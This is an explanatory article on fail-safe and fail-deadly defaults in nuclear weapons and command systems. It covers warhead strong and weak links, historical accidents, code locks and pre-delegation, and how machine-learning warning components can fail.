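# Fail-Safe and Fail-Deadly Defaults in Nuclear Weapon Systems, and How Machine-Learning Components Fail Within Them

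## What it means for a system to fail in a chosen direction

In a fail-safe nuclear weapon system, a failure prevents nuclear use. For example, a warhead without power cannot detonate, and a crew without an order does not launch. In a fail-deadly system, a failure or a loss of contact with the national leadership leads to retaliation or enables it. Militaries face this choice for warheads, chains of command, and any software they place between a sensor and a launch order, including software trained on data.

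The *failure direction* of a component or system is whether the output it gives when it fails moves toward nuclear use or away from it. Its *default state* is the state it takes when power, signal or instruction is missing. A *safe state* is one that is acceptable however long it lasts and that the system can reach without the part that failed. Engineers can find a machine's default state by cutting its power, signal or instructions, but people can disagree about whether that state is safe, because that is a judgement about consequences.

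Reliability measures how often a system does what it should, which is separate from what the system does when it fails. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) describes a false alarm in June 1980 that shows the difference. NORAD, the North American command that watches for missile attack, constantly tested its lines to other headquarters by sending filler messages, which had the same form as real attack messages but with a zero in the field for the number of missiles detected. When a chip in a communications computer failed, it put random digits in that field, and screens at Strategic Air Command showed missiles on their way. About 100 B-52 bomber crews received orders to start their engines. The messages carried none of the standard error checks. With a check, the chip would have failed just as often, but the receiving computer would probably have rejected the corrupted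 message.

The officers on duty cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds, partly because NORAD itself had no sign of an attack and the displays followed no logical pattern. The component failed toward nuclear use, but the larger system, which included people with a few minutes to think, did not.

A *fail-operational* system keeps working after a fault. Designers want this when stopping is not an option, as in a spacecraft during ascent, and they usually achieve it with redundant parts. The space shuttle, in Borning's account, carried four computers running the same software and a fifth running different software. Redundancy raises reliability, but it doesn't determine what happens once all the backups have failed, and it can introduce new faults. The first shuttle launch was delayed at the last minute by a fault that had a 1-in-67 chance of putting the redundant computers out of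 sync at startup. Redundancy also helps only if the parts fail independently. In 1975, a fire in one cable tray at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled a large number of redundant safety systems. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent parts or makes them give false outputs.

### The train brake and the reactor

George Westinghouse's first railway air brake, of 1869, sent compressed air down a pipe from the locomotive to push the brakes on, so a burst hose left the train without brakes. In his automatic brake, which followed in the early 1870s, a drop in pressure applies the brakes instead. The locomotive keeps the pipe full of compressed air while the train runs, and each car carries its own reservoir of compressed air. When the pressure in the pipe falls, a valve on each car lets air from the reservoir into the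 brake cylinder. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe, and a split hose or a parted coupling also applies the brakes because it lets the air escape.

Reservoirs and cylinders leak, so the air brakes on a parked train eventually release, and crews have to secure the train with hand brakes. The default state, in which air alone holds the train, is therefore safe only for a limited time, which matters when defining a safe state.

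US nuclear regulation makes the same principle a legal requirement. Criterion 23 of the General Design Criteria for nuclear power plants (10 CFR 50, Appendix A) covers the protection system, which senses trouble and starts the shutdown. This system must "fail into a safe state", or into one that the designer has shown to be acceptable on other stated grounds, if it is disconnected, loses energy such as electric power or instrument air, or is exposed to adverse conditions such as fire, steam or radiation. Criterion 21 covers reliability and requires, among other things, that no single failure cause the loss of the protection function. A system that meets Criterion 21 must still be designed to fail in the way Criterion 23 requires.

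In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a loss of current drops the rods in and stops the chain reaction. Radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel, so Criterion 34 requires a system to remove the residual heat. Criterion 17 requires on-site and off-site power supplies, each sufficient to keep the core cooled if the other fails. The shutdown can be fail-safe, but cooling that depends on powered pumps has to be fail-operational, because the fuel still needs cooling when a power supply fails.

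Both examples depend on a safe state that nearly everyone agrees on. An unnecessary stop delays a train, and an unnecessary shutdown interrupts a reactor's electricity production. These losses are small compared with a collision or a meltdown, so the designer can make the train stop or the reactor shut down whenever there is doubt. Exceptions, such as a train in a burning tunnel that should keep moving, are rare enough for engineers to handle individually.

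### Always and never

A US nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this always/never requirement a dilemma. Scott Sagan took up Feaver's phrase and wrote that the military commands in charge of US weapons faced an impossible task, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

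The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2015) lists "deliberate unauthorized use" and "denial of authorized use" as separate dangers to protect against. US Strategic Command, which is in charge of the country's strategic nuclear forces, also has an instruction on the operational testing of nuclear weapon systems, which *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines.

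Within a single warhead, the devices that prevent an accidental detonation do little to obstruct a proper order. A strong link is a safety switch that stays open unless it receives a unique signal, and a weak link is an essential part that an accident destroys first. Across a whole arsenal, preventing unintended use conflicts more with ensuring that the weapons work when ordered, because the arsenal exists for deterrence. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a terrible reply. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, gives the usual view that the threat is credible only if retaliation is certain under all circumstances, including after a surprise attack. If that is right, an arsenal that does not retaliate after a real attack has also failed.

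A railway's brake hose is rarely attacked on purpose, but a nuclear power's communications have an enemy with a reason to attack them. If weapons stay unfired by default when communications go silent, an attacker who can cause that silence can avoid retaliation. Borning quotes the retired general Brent Scowcroft, who thought attacks on leadership and command systems were among the most militarily efficient kinds, and much easier than trying to destroy every enemy weapon. A civilian designer can treat a missing signal as a reason to stop, but in a nuclear war it may be the first result of a successful attack.

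Two facts, whether the attack is real and whether the system launches, give four cases.

| | The system launches | The system does not launch |
|---|---|---|
| **The attack is real** | Retaliation, as threatened | **Failed launch**, if there was a valid order to carry out |
| **There is no attack** | **Wrong launch** | Correct silence |

A *wrong launch* is nuclear use that should not have happened, and a *failed launch* is a valid order that is not carried out. Borning described two similar possible errors in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that President Reagan proposed in 1983: failing to stop a real attack and activating on a false alarm.

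The table is less precise than the definitions, especially in the top right cell, which combines two different cases. In the first, a leader survives an attack and decides against retaliation, so the system does not launch and nothing has failed. In the second, the attack kills everyone with authority to decide, so no order is ever given. Under a strict reading of the definition, this is not a failure to launch either, but it is the case that most worries people who want retaliation to be certain. One remedy is to delegate authority or leave standing instructions in advance, so that a valid order already exists when contact is lost.

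The left-hand column also needs qualifying. A launch during a real attack can still be wrong if nobody with authority ordered it. A president might also order first use when no nuclear attack is under way. Under the table, that would be a wrong launch whether or not the order was legal. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System*, adds that a decision must be legitimate, rational and well informed as well as authorised. A system can transmit a valid order perfectly and still cause a disaster if the order came from bad judgement, which no choice of default state can prevent.

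Safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use tend to make nuclear weapons less effective in operation, according to War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The clearest example is the timing of a launch. Under launch-on-warning, a state fires when its sensors report incoming missiles, before any warhead has exploded. This keeps its land-based missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but a sensor fault could lead it to launch by mistake. A state that waits until after the attack to respond has much better evidence that the attack is real, but may have fewer weapons and working radios left.

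The tendency weakens when the weapons are hard to destroy. Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, argues that a president can viably choose to wait because missile submarines at sea survive a surprise attack. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer whom Borning cites, proposed withholding the authority to strike for 24 hours after a Soviet attack. Davis, a former senior Defense Department official, would likewise have the United States assume that it could delay its response to surprise nuclear use for many hours. Borning pointed out that Blair's plan would require communications to survive long enough to carry the order. The disagreement about defaults is therefore partly about engineering, and better communications links would narrow it.

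A state that fears a failed launch can try to make its command system fail-operational, with hardened equipment and duplicate links. If it doubts that these will survive, it can choose a fail-deadly design, in which the loss of contact itself releases launch authority or triggers retaliation. The best-known example is the Soviet Perimeter system, whose degree of automation is disputed.

The word "fail-deadly" is modelled on "fail-safe", but its first use is hard to establish. It was in print by February 1987, when Borning wrote in a footnote that forces in a crisis might go into a "fail-deadly" mode and launch retaliatory missiles after some period without communication. He put the term in quotation marks and gave no source, so it may already have been in circulation. He said that such plans, if they existed, were highly classified, and cited Paul Bracken's 1983 book on the command of nuclear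 forces for a discussion of what they might look like. The idea was familiar to senior officials by then, since Borning also quoted Harold Brown, a former secretary of defense, who held that an attack on the leadership ought to make the response all-out.

### The system that carries the order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, links and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. According to Harvey, the American system detects and characterises an attack, brings the president and senior advisers into a conference, sends the president's authenticated decision to the forces, and keeps control of whatever forces survive. Satellites detect the heat of a rising missile within minutes of launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself about 10 to 20 minutes after launch. Because the two kinds of sensor rely on different physics, a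 single fault or natural event is unlikely to cause errors in both. Command posts on the ground and in aircraft interpret the warning and host the conference. Only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and satellite, radio and land lines carry the order to missile crews, bomber bases and submarines. The system is meant to have two survivable and physically distinct links between the president and the forces. It must also meet the always/never requirement, which in command terms means providing both positive control (the weapons respond to a proper order) and negative control (they do not respond to anything else).

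### Components that learn from data

A machine-learning model could do part of this work, for example by judging whether a bright spot in a satellite image is a missile. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers train it on labelled examples, such as infrared images marked "launch" or "no launch", by repeatedly making small changes to the parameters to reduce the difference between its outputs and the labels. The final parameter values determine how the model tells a missile from a forest fire, and nobody writes that rule down. Good test results are therefore evidence of how the model will perform on inputs that resemble the examples. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it meets in use, such as a change of sensor, season or missile type. An *out-of-distribution input* is a single input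 unlike anything the training data represents. A nuclear warning model would face this gap from the start, because no data set contains a real large-scale missile attack and engineers would have to use test launches and simulations instead.

Handwritten software has a related weakness. On October 5, 1960, as Borning recounts, NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent. A radar at Thule in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying how the system should act. Borning also complained more broadly that computer systems typically give no sign that a situation has exceeded their limits. Engineers in 1960 could at least find the missing case in a specification and add it, but a learned model has no such document to correct. Unlike a brake valve, it also has no default state. If power fails, the model gives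 no output, and the equipment around it determines what happens next. If the power stays on but the image arrives blank or garbled, an ordinary classifier still computes an answer. Unless its designers have provided for that case, the answer could be either "launch" or "no launch".

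## Warheads built to become inert when damaged

Modern US nuclear warheads are fail-safe because damage leaves them unable to detonate. Designers place a barrier around the parts that fire the weapon, control access through it with strong links, and rely on a weak link in case the barrier fails. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which integrates US warheads into complete systems, call these measures isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. The engineers developed these measures in the late 1960s and early 1970s, after several aircraft accidents exposed the weaknesses of older safety switches.

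### Sealed weapons and the Goldsboro accident

Early US nuclear bombs were safe in storage because they were incomplete. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, describe how crews kept a capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb and inserted it shortly before use, often on the way to the target. While the capsule was out, a crash could set off the chemical explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. This procedure was too slow once the United States wanted weapons ready for immediate use, and nobody could insert a capsule into a missile warhead in flight. From the late 1950s, sealed-pit weapons kept the nuclear material (the pit) and the explosive together permanently, so safety depended on how the complete weapon behaved in an accident.

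In a sealed-pit weapon, the explosive surrounds the pit, and detonators have to set it off in a coordinated way to compress the pit evenly. A fire or a crash is more likely to set off the explosive at one point, which deforms the pit without compressing it evenly. Sandia Laboratories' *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments* (1972) defines a weapon as *one-point safe* if a detonation that starts at any single point in the explosive has an extremely small probability of producing a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. One-point safety is a property of the nuclear package itself, so it doesn't depend on a switch working.

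One-point safety does not prevent contamination. In January 1966, a B-52 bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and the explosive in two of its four bombs detonated on the ground. The explosions produced no nuclear yield but scattered radioactive material, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. One-point safety also does not protect against stray electricity that reaches the weapon's detonators and fires them together, as in an intended detonation. Designers therefore need a separate way to keep electricity from the detonators.

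In the 1950s, engineers used switches that left an air gap in the firing circuit. Small electric motors running on the aircraft's 28-volt supply closed most of these switches. A switch without power stayed open, which was the right default, but a damaged cable carrying 28 volts could drive it closed. Engineers also assumed that a fire would melt soldered joints and break the circuits, and that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. Plummer and Greenwood call relying on these assumptions a fatal flaw, because some had no technical basis. A short circuit could instead cause further damage with unpredictable results.

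On January 24, 1961, the right wing of a B-52 failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs separated from the aircraft as it broke up. One came down by parachute with little damage, while the other fell freely and broke apart on impact. Neither bomb's explosive detonated. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) reproduces in full the Defense Department's public narrative of the accident, which omits the positions of the safety switches. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, reportedly concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear detonation. Accounts differ on how many of the other safeguards had failed.

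In the accident, the bombs left an aircraft and fell, much as they would in a deliberate attack, so a device that sensed only the fall could not distinguish the two. After the accidents of the 1960s, engineers tested cables, circuit boards and the existing electromechanical switches under accident conditions. Donnell reports that these parts behaved unpredictably and could let electricity already present in the weapon system reach the circuits that charge the weapon for firing. The switches at Goldsboro had prevented detonation, but the tests gave no assurance that similar switches would do so in another accident.

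### The barrier, the strong link and the weak link

*Isolation* means keeping energy away from the parts required for detonation. Designers enclose these parts in an exclusion region, whose barrier blocks any energy strong enough to cause a nuclear yield above the four-pound limit. Every electrical conductor that enters the region passes through safety switches. A premature firing signal elsewhere in the missile or aircraft therefore stops at the barrier, and engineers don't have to predict every fault that might produce one. Plummer and Greenwood point out that a perfect barrier would make a weapon perfectly safe but also useless. The strong link provides a way for the firing energy to pass through the barrier.

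*Incompatibility* means that the signals and energy that operate the weapon must be unlike anything an accident is likely to supply. For example, designers avoid 440-volt, three-phase power because it is a common commercial supply (Wolfgang, 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*). The strong link applies the same principle to information. It has two drivers, which are solenoids or motors, and a mechanism that checks whether they move in the correct sequence, often 24 steps long. If they do, the mechanism lets energy through the barrier. In most strong links, a wrong sequence locks the mechanism, and further inputs can neither advance nor reset it.

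If each of the 24 steps went one of two ways at random, an accident would produce the right sequence about once in 17 million attempts. Real electrical faults are not random in this way, so engineers also analyse each sequence to make sure natural sources are unlikely to generate it. A damaged cable carrying a steady 28 volts could close a 1950s switch, but it does not carry the sequence a strong link requires.

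Most US weapons with strong links have two of them in series. An *intent* strong link responds to a signal that results from a human decision. Sandia's 1972 report describes one way to generate this signal in a bomber, in which a crew member turns a knob to wind a spring that produces a series of electrical pulses as it unwinds. A *trajectory* strong link responds to the conditions of flight, such as the acceleration of a missile. The report notes that such a sensor cannot distinguish an intended launch from an accidental one, and that a tumbling weapon can mimic the conditions of some launches. The intent strong link guards against these cases. Designers also use different mechanisms for the two strong links, so that one kind of fault is less likely to defeat both.

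Atomic demolition munitions were nuclear charges that ground troops carried to the target and set off with a timer. They never flew, so they had no distinctive acceleration to sense. A special container replaced the environmental check for these weapons, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter on the security of nuclear weapons.

*Inoperability* covers accidents severe enough to break the barrier. No barrier survives unlimited heat or force, so designers choose a part the weapon needs to detonate, called the weak link, and make it fail at a lower level of heat or force than the strong link. The weak link is often the capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators, built from materials that melt at a relatively low temperature. In a jet-fuel fire, these materials melt and the capacitor permanently stops working. The weapon then cannot detonate, even if the strong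 links later fail and let electricity through.

A weapon in this condition meets the definition of a safe state with respect to nuclear yield. It stays in that state because a melted capacitor does not recover, whereas the air brakes on a parked train eventually leak and release. Reaching this state also does not depend on the strong link, which may be about to fail. However, the explosive and the nuclear material remain dangerous, and the fire can still spread contamination.

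### A fuel fire, minute by minute

The weak link protects the weapon only if it fails before the strong link does. Wolfgang calls this the thermal race and compares it to a fire reaching an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock. The failure temperatures of real links are closer together than in that comparison, and they vary from one manufactured part to the next.

Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, work through a simple case with one weak link and one strong link. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real weapon. Both links start at 100 °C. The weak link heats by 2 °C a minute and the strong link by 2.1 °C. The weak link fails at a temperature between 200 and 600 °C, and the strong link at one between 500 and 1,000 °C, with every temperature in each range equally likely. The shares in the table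 follow from these assumptions.

| Minutes into the fire | Weak link temperature | Strong link temperature | Weak links that have failed | Strong links that have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 °C | 100 °C | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 200 °C | 205 °C | 0%, failures begin | 0% |
| 150 | 400 °C | 415 °C | 50% | 0% |
| About 190 | 481 °C | 500 °C | 70% | 0%, failures begin |
| 250 | 600 °C | 625 °C | 100% | 25% |
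| About 429 | 957 °C | 1,000 °C | 100% | 100% |

For the first 190 minutes, the strong link holds and isolates the weapon. After minute 250, every weak link has failed and the weapon is inert, so a strong link failure no longer matters. The danger is in the hour between, when a quarter of strong links fail. During that hour, the chance that the weak link is still working falls from 30 percent to zero, averaging about 15 percent. Multiplying a quarter by 15 percent gives 3.7 percent, the probability that Helton and colleagues calculate for the strong link failing first.

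Suppose a weapon's weak link, a capacitor, fails at 400 °C and its strong link at 750 °C, the middle of each range. The capacitor fails after 150 minutes and the strong link after about 310, so the weapon can no longer fire by the time stray electricity could get in. If the weak link instead fails at 590 °C and the strong link at 510 °C, the strong link fails after about 195 minutes and the capacitor after 245. For those 50 minutes, the capacitor still works and nothing can be relied on to keep stray electricity away from it.

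Helton and colleagues call this a loss of assured safety. It does not by itself cause a detonation, because electricity would still have to reach the firing circuits in a usable form while those circuits were working. But once the strong link has failed, the design no longer guarantees that this cannot happen.

Small differences in heating have a large effect on the result. The same calculation gives 2.5 percent if both parts heat at the same rate, so a strong link that heats 5 percent faster raises the risk by about half. Designers therefore try to place the weak link next to the strong link, so that both are exposed to the same fire. Plummer and Greenwood report that in the first generation of strong links, in the early 1970s, the capacitor was sometimes too far away, and a local hot spot could compromise the strong link before the capacitor failed.

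For the same reason, a hotter fire can be safer than a cooler one. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories warn in slides that a very severe environment is not necessarily the most hazardous. An intense fire around the whole weapon might destroy the capacitor quickly, while a smaller flame on one side might heat only the strong link.

### The limits set in 1968

On January 21, 1968, a B-52 with four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four. Less than two months later, Carl Walske, who chaired the Defense Department's Military Liaison Committee, sent the Atomic Energy Commission numerical limits for accidental detonation. Wolfgang reproduces them from the letter of March 14, 1968:

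- In normal storage and operation, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in 1,000,000,000 over the lifetime of a weapon.
- In abnormal environments, such as a fire or a crash, it must not exceed 1 in 1,000,000 for each accident or exposure.

Both limits apply before the weapon receives its prearm signal, which in Walske's letter meant the launch. They cover malfunctions of the weapon's own components, so they do not apply to a launch a president orders because of a false warning. Code locks, which guard against unauthorized people, are a separate safeguard.

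The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons at the time. If each one only just met the first limit, the chance that at least one would detonate in normal conditions during its lifetime would be about 1 in 33,000. The Energy Department later adopted requirements with the same two numbers, which Donnell quotes from a 2009 order.

Designers combine independent parts, whose failure probabilities multiply, because a single switch that fails only once in a million accidents would be very expensive to build and almost impossible to verify by testing. In Wolfgang's simplified example, a weapon has an ordinary internal switch and two strong links, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. All three must fail for energy to get through, so the probability under normal conditions is 1 in 1,000,000,000. If a vehicle accident brings down a power line and damages the ordinary switch, the two strong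 links keep the probability at 1 in 1,000,000.

A fire invalidates this calculation because it heats both strong links at once. They no longer fail independently, and nobody can assume that each still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. The result is a common-cause failure of the kind that defeated the redundant systems at Browns Ferry. Adding a third strong link of similar strength would not help, since a long enough fire would destroy that one too. The weak link helps because the heat that threatens the strong links also disables the weapon.

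### When a safety device makes a dud

A nuclear weapon must remain fully reliable in a normal environment, but in an abnormal one it only has to remain safe. The Defense Department has in effect agreed in advance that a burned or crushed warhead need not work. This removes most of the conflict between "always" and "never" in a damaged weapon, but the conflict returns if a safety device fails in a weapon that has had no accident.

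The W47, the warhead on early Polaris submarine missiles, is the best-known case. Its mechanical safing device reportedly left many warheads likely to be duds. Accounts usually describe the device as a wire of neutron-absorbing material that a motor was supposed to pull out of the pit when the warhead was armed. The wire became brittle in storage, and if it broke or jammed, the material left inside would prevent a nuclear explosion. Published estimates of the share of warheads affected vary.

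The W47 failed safe with respect to accidental detonation, but for a country that relied on submarines to retaliate after a surprise attack, the same fault created a serious danger that retaliation would fail. It was also a common-cause failure, because every warhead with the same ageing wire shared the weakness. A fault that makes a weapon inert can also go unnoticed for longer than one that makes it detonate, because an inert warhead in storage looks the same as a working one.

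Strong links carry a smaller version of this risk. A mechanism that locks after one wrong sequence protects against random signals in a crash, but it would also lock if a fault garbled the correct signal during a real launch. Designers accept this and try to make the mechanism reliable. According to Plummer and Greenwood, one motive for the second generation of strong links in the 1980s was to increase reliability by using simpler mechanisms with fewer parts.

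### Why designers can choose the direction

Designers could choose how these warheads fail partly because they reduced the number of parts that safety depended on. Sandia reported in 1972 that the connections between a weapon's major parts were becoming more complicated, so more of those parts affected nuclear safety. The exclusion region reversed this trend, allowing engineers to concentrate on a few safety-critical features and control how each was designed and made.

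Designers also chose features that depend on basic physical properties. Donnell gives melting temperature, electrical conductivity and tensile strength as examples. A capacitor can melt without power, an instruction or a sensor to detect an accident, so there is no detection step that can go wrong.

Building warheads to become inert when damaged matters most in accidents that nobody has imagined. In December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana and caught fire. The weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Donnell's standard of *assured safety* requires a design to be safe whether or not anyone has considered the particular accident. A weak link can meet this standard without a list of possible fires, provided that any fire hot enough to defeat the strong links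 destroys the weak link first.

That condition is hard to meet, as the hot spots in the first generation showed. Donnell acknowledges that some aspects of a design never reach the perfection that "assured" implies, and independent reviewers look for those shortfalls. Many weapons also went without the new devices for decades. Plummer and Greenwood wrote in 1998 that the oldest weapons in the stockpile still had no strong links of this kind, but Wolfgang wrote in 2012 that all modern US weapon systems followed the three principles.

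Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies the safety of complex systems, argues that simplicity was the main reason for this success. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she credits the three principles and simple mechanical devices, and says that designers avoided software in the systems that prevent accidental detonation. Her historical evidence is weaker than her engineering argument. She cites Palomares and Thule as accidents in which the approach prevented a detonation, but both happened before Sandia developed strong links. US nuclear weapons were in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980 without a nuclear detonation, but most of these also happened before strong links, so the record provides little evidence of how much the new devices added.

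Leveson contrasts warhead parts with software, which can cause an accident even when nothing breaks. When the Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs during descent, the legs produced brief false signals, as expected. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both worked as specified, so there was no broken part that an engineer could have designed to fail safely. Leveson concludes that designers of nuclear command systems should use as little software as they can and exclude artificial intelligence, which she considers impossible to assure. A warhead designer can measure the temperature at which a capacitor melts, but no comparable physical property determines what a program will do with an input its programmers misunderstood.

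## Command chains in which a missing order blocks use or changes who decides

The strong links in a US warhead open for anyone who can send the right signals. Preventing unordered use of an undamaged warhead therefore depends on the command chain, which runs from a national leader to the people who turn the launch keys. When one part of the chain loses contact with the rest, the silence can have three different effects:

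- It can *block* use, so that nothing launches until contact returns.
- It can *transfer* the decision, or the means of carrying it out, to someone else.
- It can *cause* a launch without any further human decision.

Analysts dispute whether the Soviet Perimeter system could launch automatically if no order arrived. In most of the American and British arrangements that have become public, a missing order either blocks use or transfers the decision to someone else.

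### Bombers that turned back without an order

In the 1950s, Strategic Air Command (SAC) wanted its bombers in the air at the first sign of an attack, because an enemy could easily destroy them on the ground. But the first sign might be a false alarm. Under a procedure that SAC adopted later in the decade, originally called "fail safe", bombers took off on warning and flew to a set point outside enemy territory. A crew turned back unless it received a coded order to continue to its target and confirmed that the order was genuine.

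SAC could instead have sent the bombers all the way unless someone recalled them. Suppose that 100 bombers take off on a false alarm and that each has an independent 1 percent chance of losing its radio. Under a recall procedure, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one crew misses the recall and attacks. The go-order procedure removes this risk because a crew without a radio turns back. In a real attack, radio failure would turn back only about one bomber in 100 under the go-order procedure and none under the recall procedure.

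The comparison changes if an enemy jams every radio at once. Under the go-order procedure, this common-cause failure makes the whole force turn back. A designer who blocks use when no order arrives therefore also has to protect the link that carries the order.

SAC later renamed the procedure "positive control", meaning that a bomber needed a positive order to continue. The phrase usually has a different meaning in NC3. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes positive control as preventing crews from scrambling to their planes without authority and from arming their weapons once airborne. In the 1950s, these controls were mostly rules for people to follow, so a crew that wrongly believed war had begun still had an aircraft, fuel and usable bombs.

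### Code locks on the weapons

A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code. The code has to be secret because a PAL is meant to stop people, unlike a strong link, which guards against accidents.

US weapons at allied bases in Europe showed why such locks were needed. *Nuclear Command and Control* quotes a report to President Kennedy by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, about German and Turkish aircraft that stood ready for take-off with US nuclear weapons on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only visible US control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot took off without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

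In 1962, Kennedy ordered technical controls on the roughly 7,000 US nuclear weapons then assigned to NATO commands. Officials presented this to Congress as protection against foreigners, but Wiesner worried most about US officers. A local commander under pressure might decide that Washington would approve using nuclear weapons if it understood how bad the situation was. With a PAL, that commander needs a code that only higher authority can send, so the weapon stays locked if communications fail before the code arrives.

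The locks spread slowly. Development began in about 1961, and some twenty years later about half of the US warheads in Europe still had four-digit code locks. Codes later grew to six and then twelve digits, which raised the number of possible combinations from ten thousand to a trillion. The designers wanted to prevent even someone with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory from detonating it without the code.

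A PAL makes a wrong launch less likely but a failed launch more likely. If an attack kills everyone who can release the codes, the surviving weapons stay locked and cannot be used. US planners worried about this from the late 1970s, when they feared a Soviet strike on the national leadership.

### The eight zeroes

A code lock blocks use only if the people beside the weapon don't have the code. Bruce Blair (2015), a former launch officer for the Minuteman, the main US land-based missile, claimed that every launch crew knew the code until 1977. He said that it was 00000000 and that the launch checklist required crews to confirm that the unlocking panel showed it.

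The Air Force denied this in a document for Congress. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes its statement that a code of eight zeroes "has never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM". The document also described launch codes that are not stored in the control centres, according to Commonplace Fun Facts (2020), a trivia blog. Blair replied that this was true only after 1977 and that the Air Force had not mentioned the change.

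Blair supported his claim with Air Force manuals. The manual in force in June 1973 specified that the code switches be set at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist included a step for a crew member to turn the enable switch but no step for entering a code. By March 1978, a new checklist required the crew to insert an unlock code first, and the launch order now supplied that code.

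SAC made the change to save money, according to a declassified SAC history of 1977. It wanted to use fewer crews, which meant letting one officer sleep while the other stayed on duty. To relax the rule that two people watch each other, SAC first had to end each control centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the centre. This is stronger evidence than the dispute over the digits, because it shows that the code was in the centre before the change and so could not have stopped a crew that had decided to launch, whatever the digits were.

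The two sides may also have used "code" to mean different things. In the manual that Blair quotes, turning the switch released a separate "secure code" from the panel. If the zeroes were only a dial setting, the Air Force could say that the code sent to the missile was not eight zeroes, and Blair could say that the crew needed no secret to send it. The published extracts do not settle the point.

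Blair thought the Air Force had worried more about delays to an ordered launch than about a launch without orders, and had violated the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive. The directive covered weapons assigned to NATO, so it did not obviously require a lock on missiles in the United States. Before 1977, a missing order blocked a Minuteman launch in practice, but only because crews obeyed the rules and other crews could intervene.

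### Blocking a missile at the silo

Some equipment faults could also bring a Minuteman closer to launch. Blair quotes a 1962 crew manual on an alarm that meant about half of the conditions for launch had been met, so one more error or malfunction could start the countdown. Crews could prevent this for about two hours and 40 minutes by putting the missile through a calibration. After that, Blair writes, SAC could only park a truck on the silo lid and hope the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened. He adds that crews did this several times during the Cold War.

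A switch in each silo blocks launch more dependably. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* describes how a worker turns a key to open a circuit, which prevents a launch command from igniting the first-stage motor. Maintenance crews already do this whenever they work in a silo. The launch crew can still monitor the missile but cannot fire it, even with a valid order and the right codes.

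The Union of Concerned Scientists wants the Air Force to leave all the switches in this position, so that people would have to visit every silo before the missiles could launch. Blair estimated that teams could return all 450 missiles, the number then deployed, to high alert in less than 12 hours. That delay prevents a hasty launch on a false warning, but it would also keep the missiles from launching before a real attack reached them. A message can open a PAL within minutes, so a PAL allows a faster response but depends on communications.

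### Passing the decision to commanders

Under *pre-delegation*, a president authorises certain commanders in advance to order nuclear use in stated circumstances. President Eisenhower approved such instructions in the late 1950s. According to Blair (2014), declassified papers show that successive presidents gave generals and admirals conditional launch authority, whereas the Soviet leadership rejected the idea.

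According to Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), the main conditions were loss of communications with national authorities and signs of nuclear detonations on American soil. Blair wrote that versions of the arrangement existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s and presumably remained in effect in 1993. Any current instructions are secret.

Requiring both silence and signs of a nuclear explosion is safer than relying on silence alone, because a broken cable can cut off a commander but does not produce signs of an explosion. Even when both conditions hold, a person has to decide whether to retaliate, and might wait, order a smaller strike or do nothing.

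The argument for pre-delegation is that an enemy has less reason to kill the president if others can still order retaliation. Critics object that it allows more people to start a nuclear war, and that they would decide with damaged communications and little information. Blair wanted the president to revoke any such authority and require explicit permission from civilian leaders.

Pre-delegation also works only if the commander has the means to act, which for a locked weapon includes the codes. A commander who has the codes can also launch without authorisation. Blair wrote in 1993 that the American and Russian militaries had custody of all the codes needed for an all-out attack, despite a widespread belief that they first had to get codes from their presidents.

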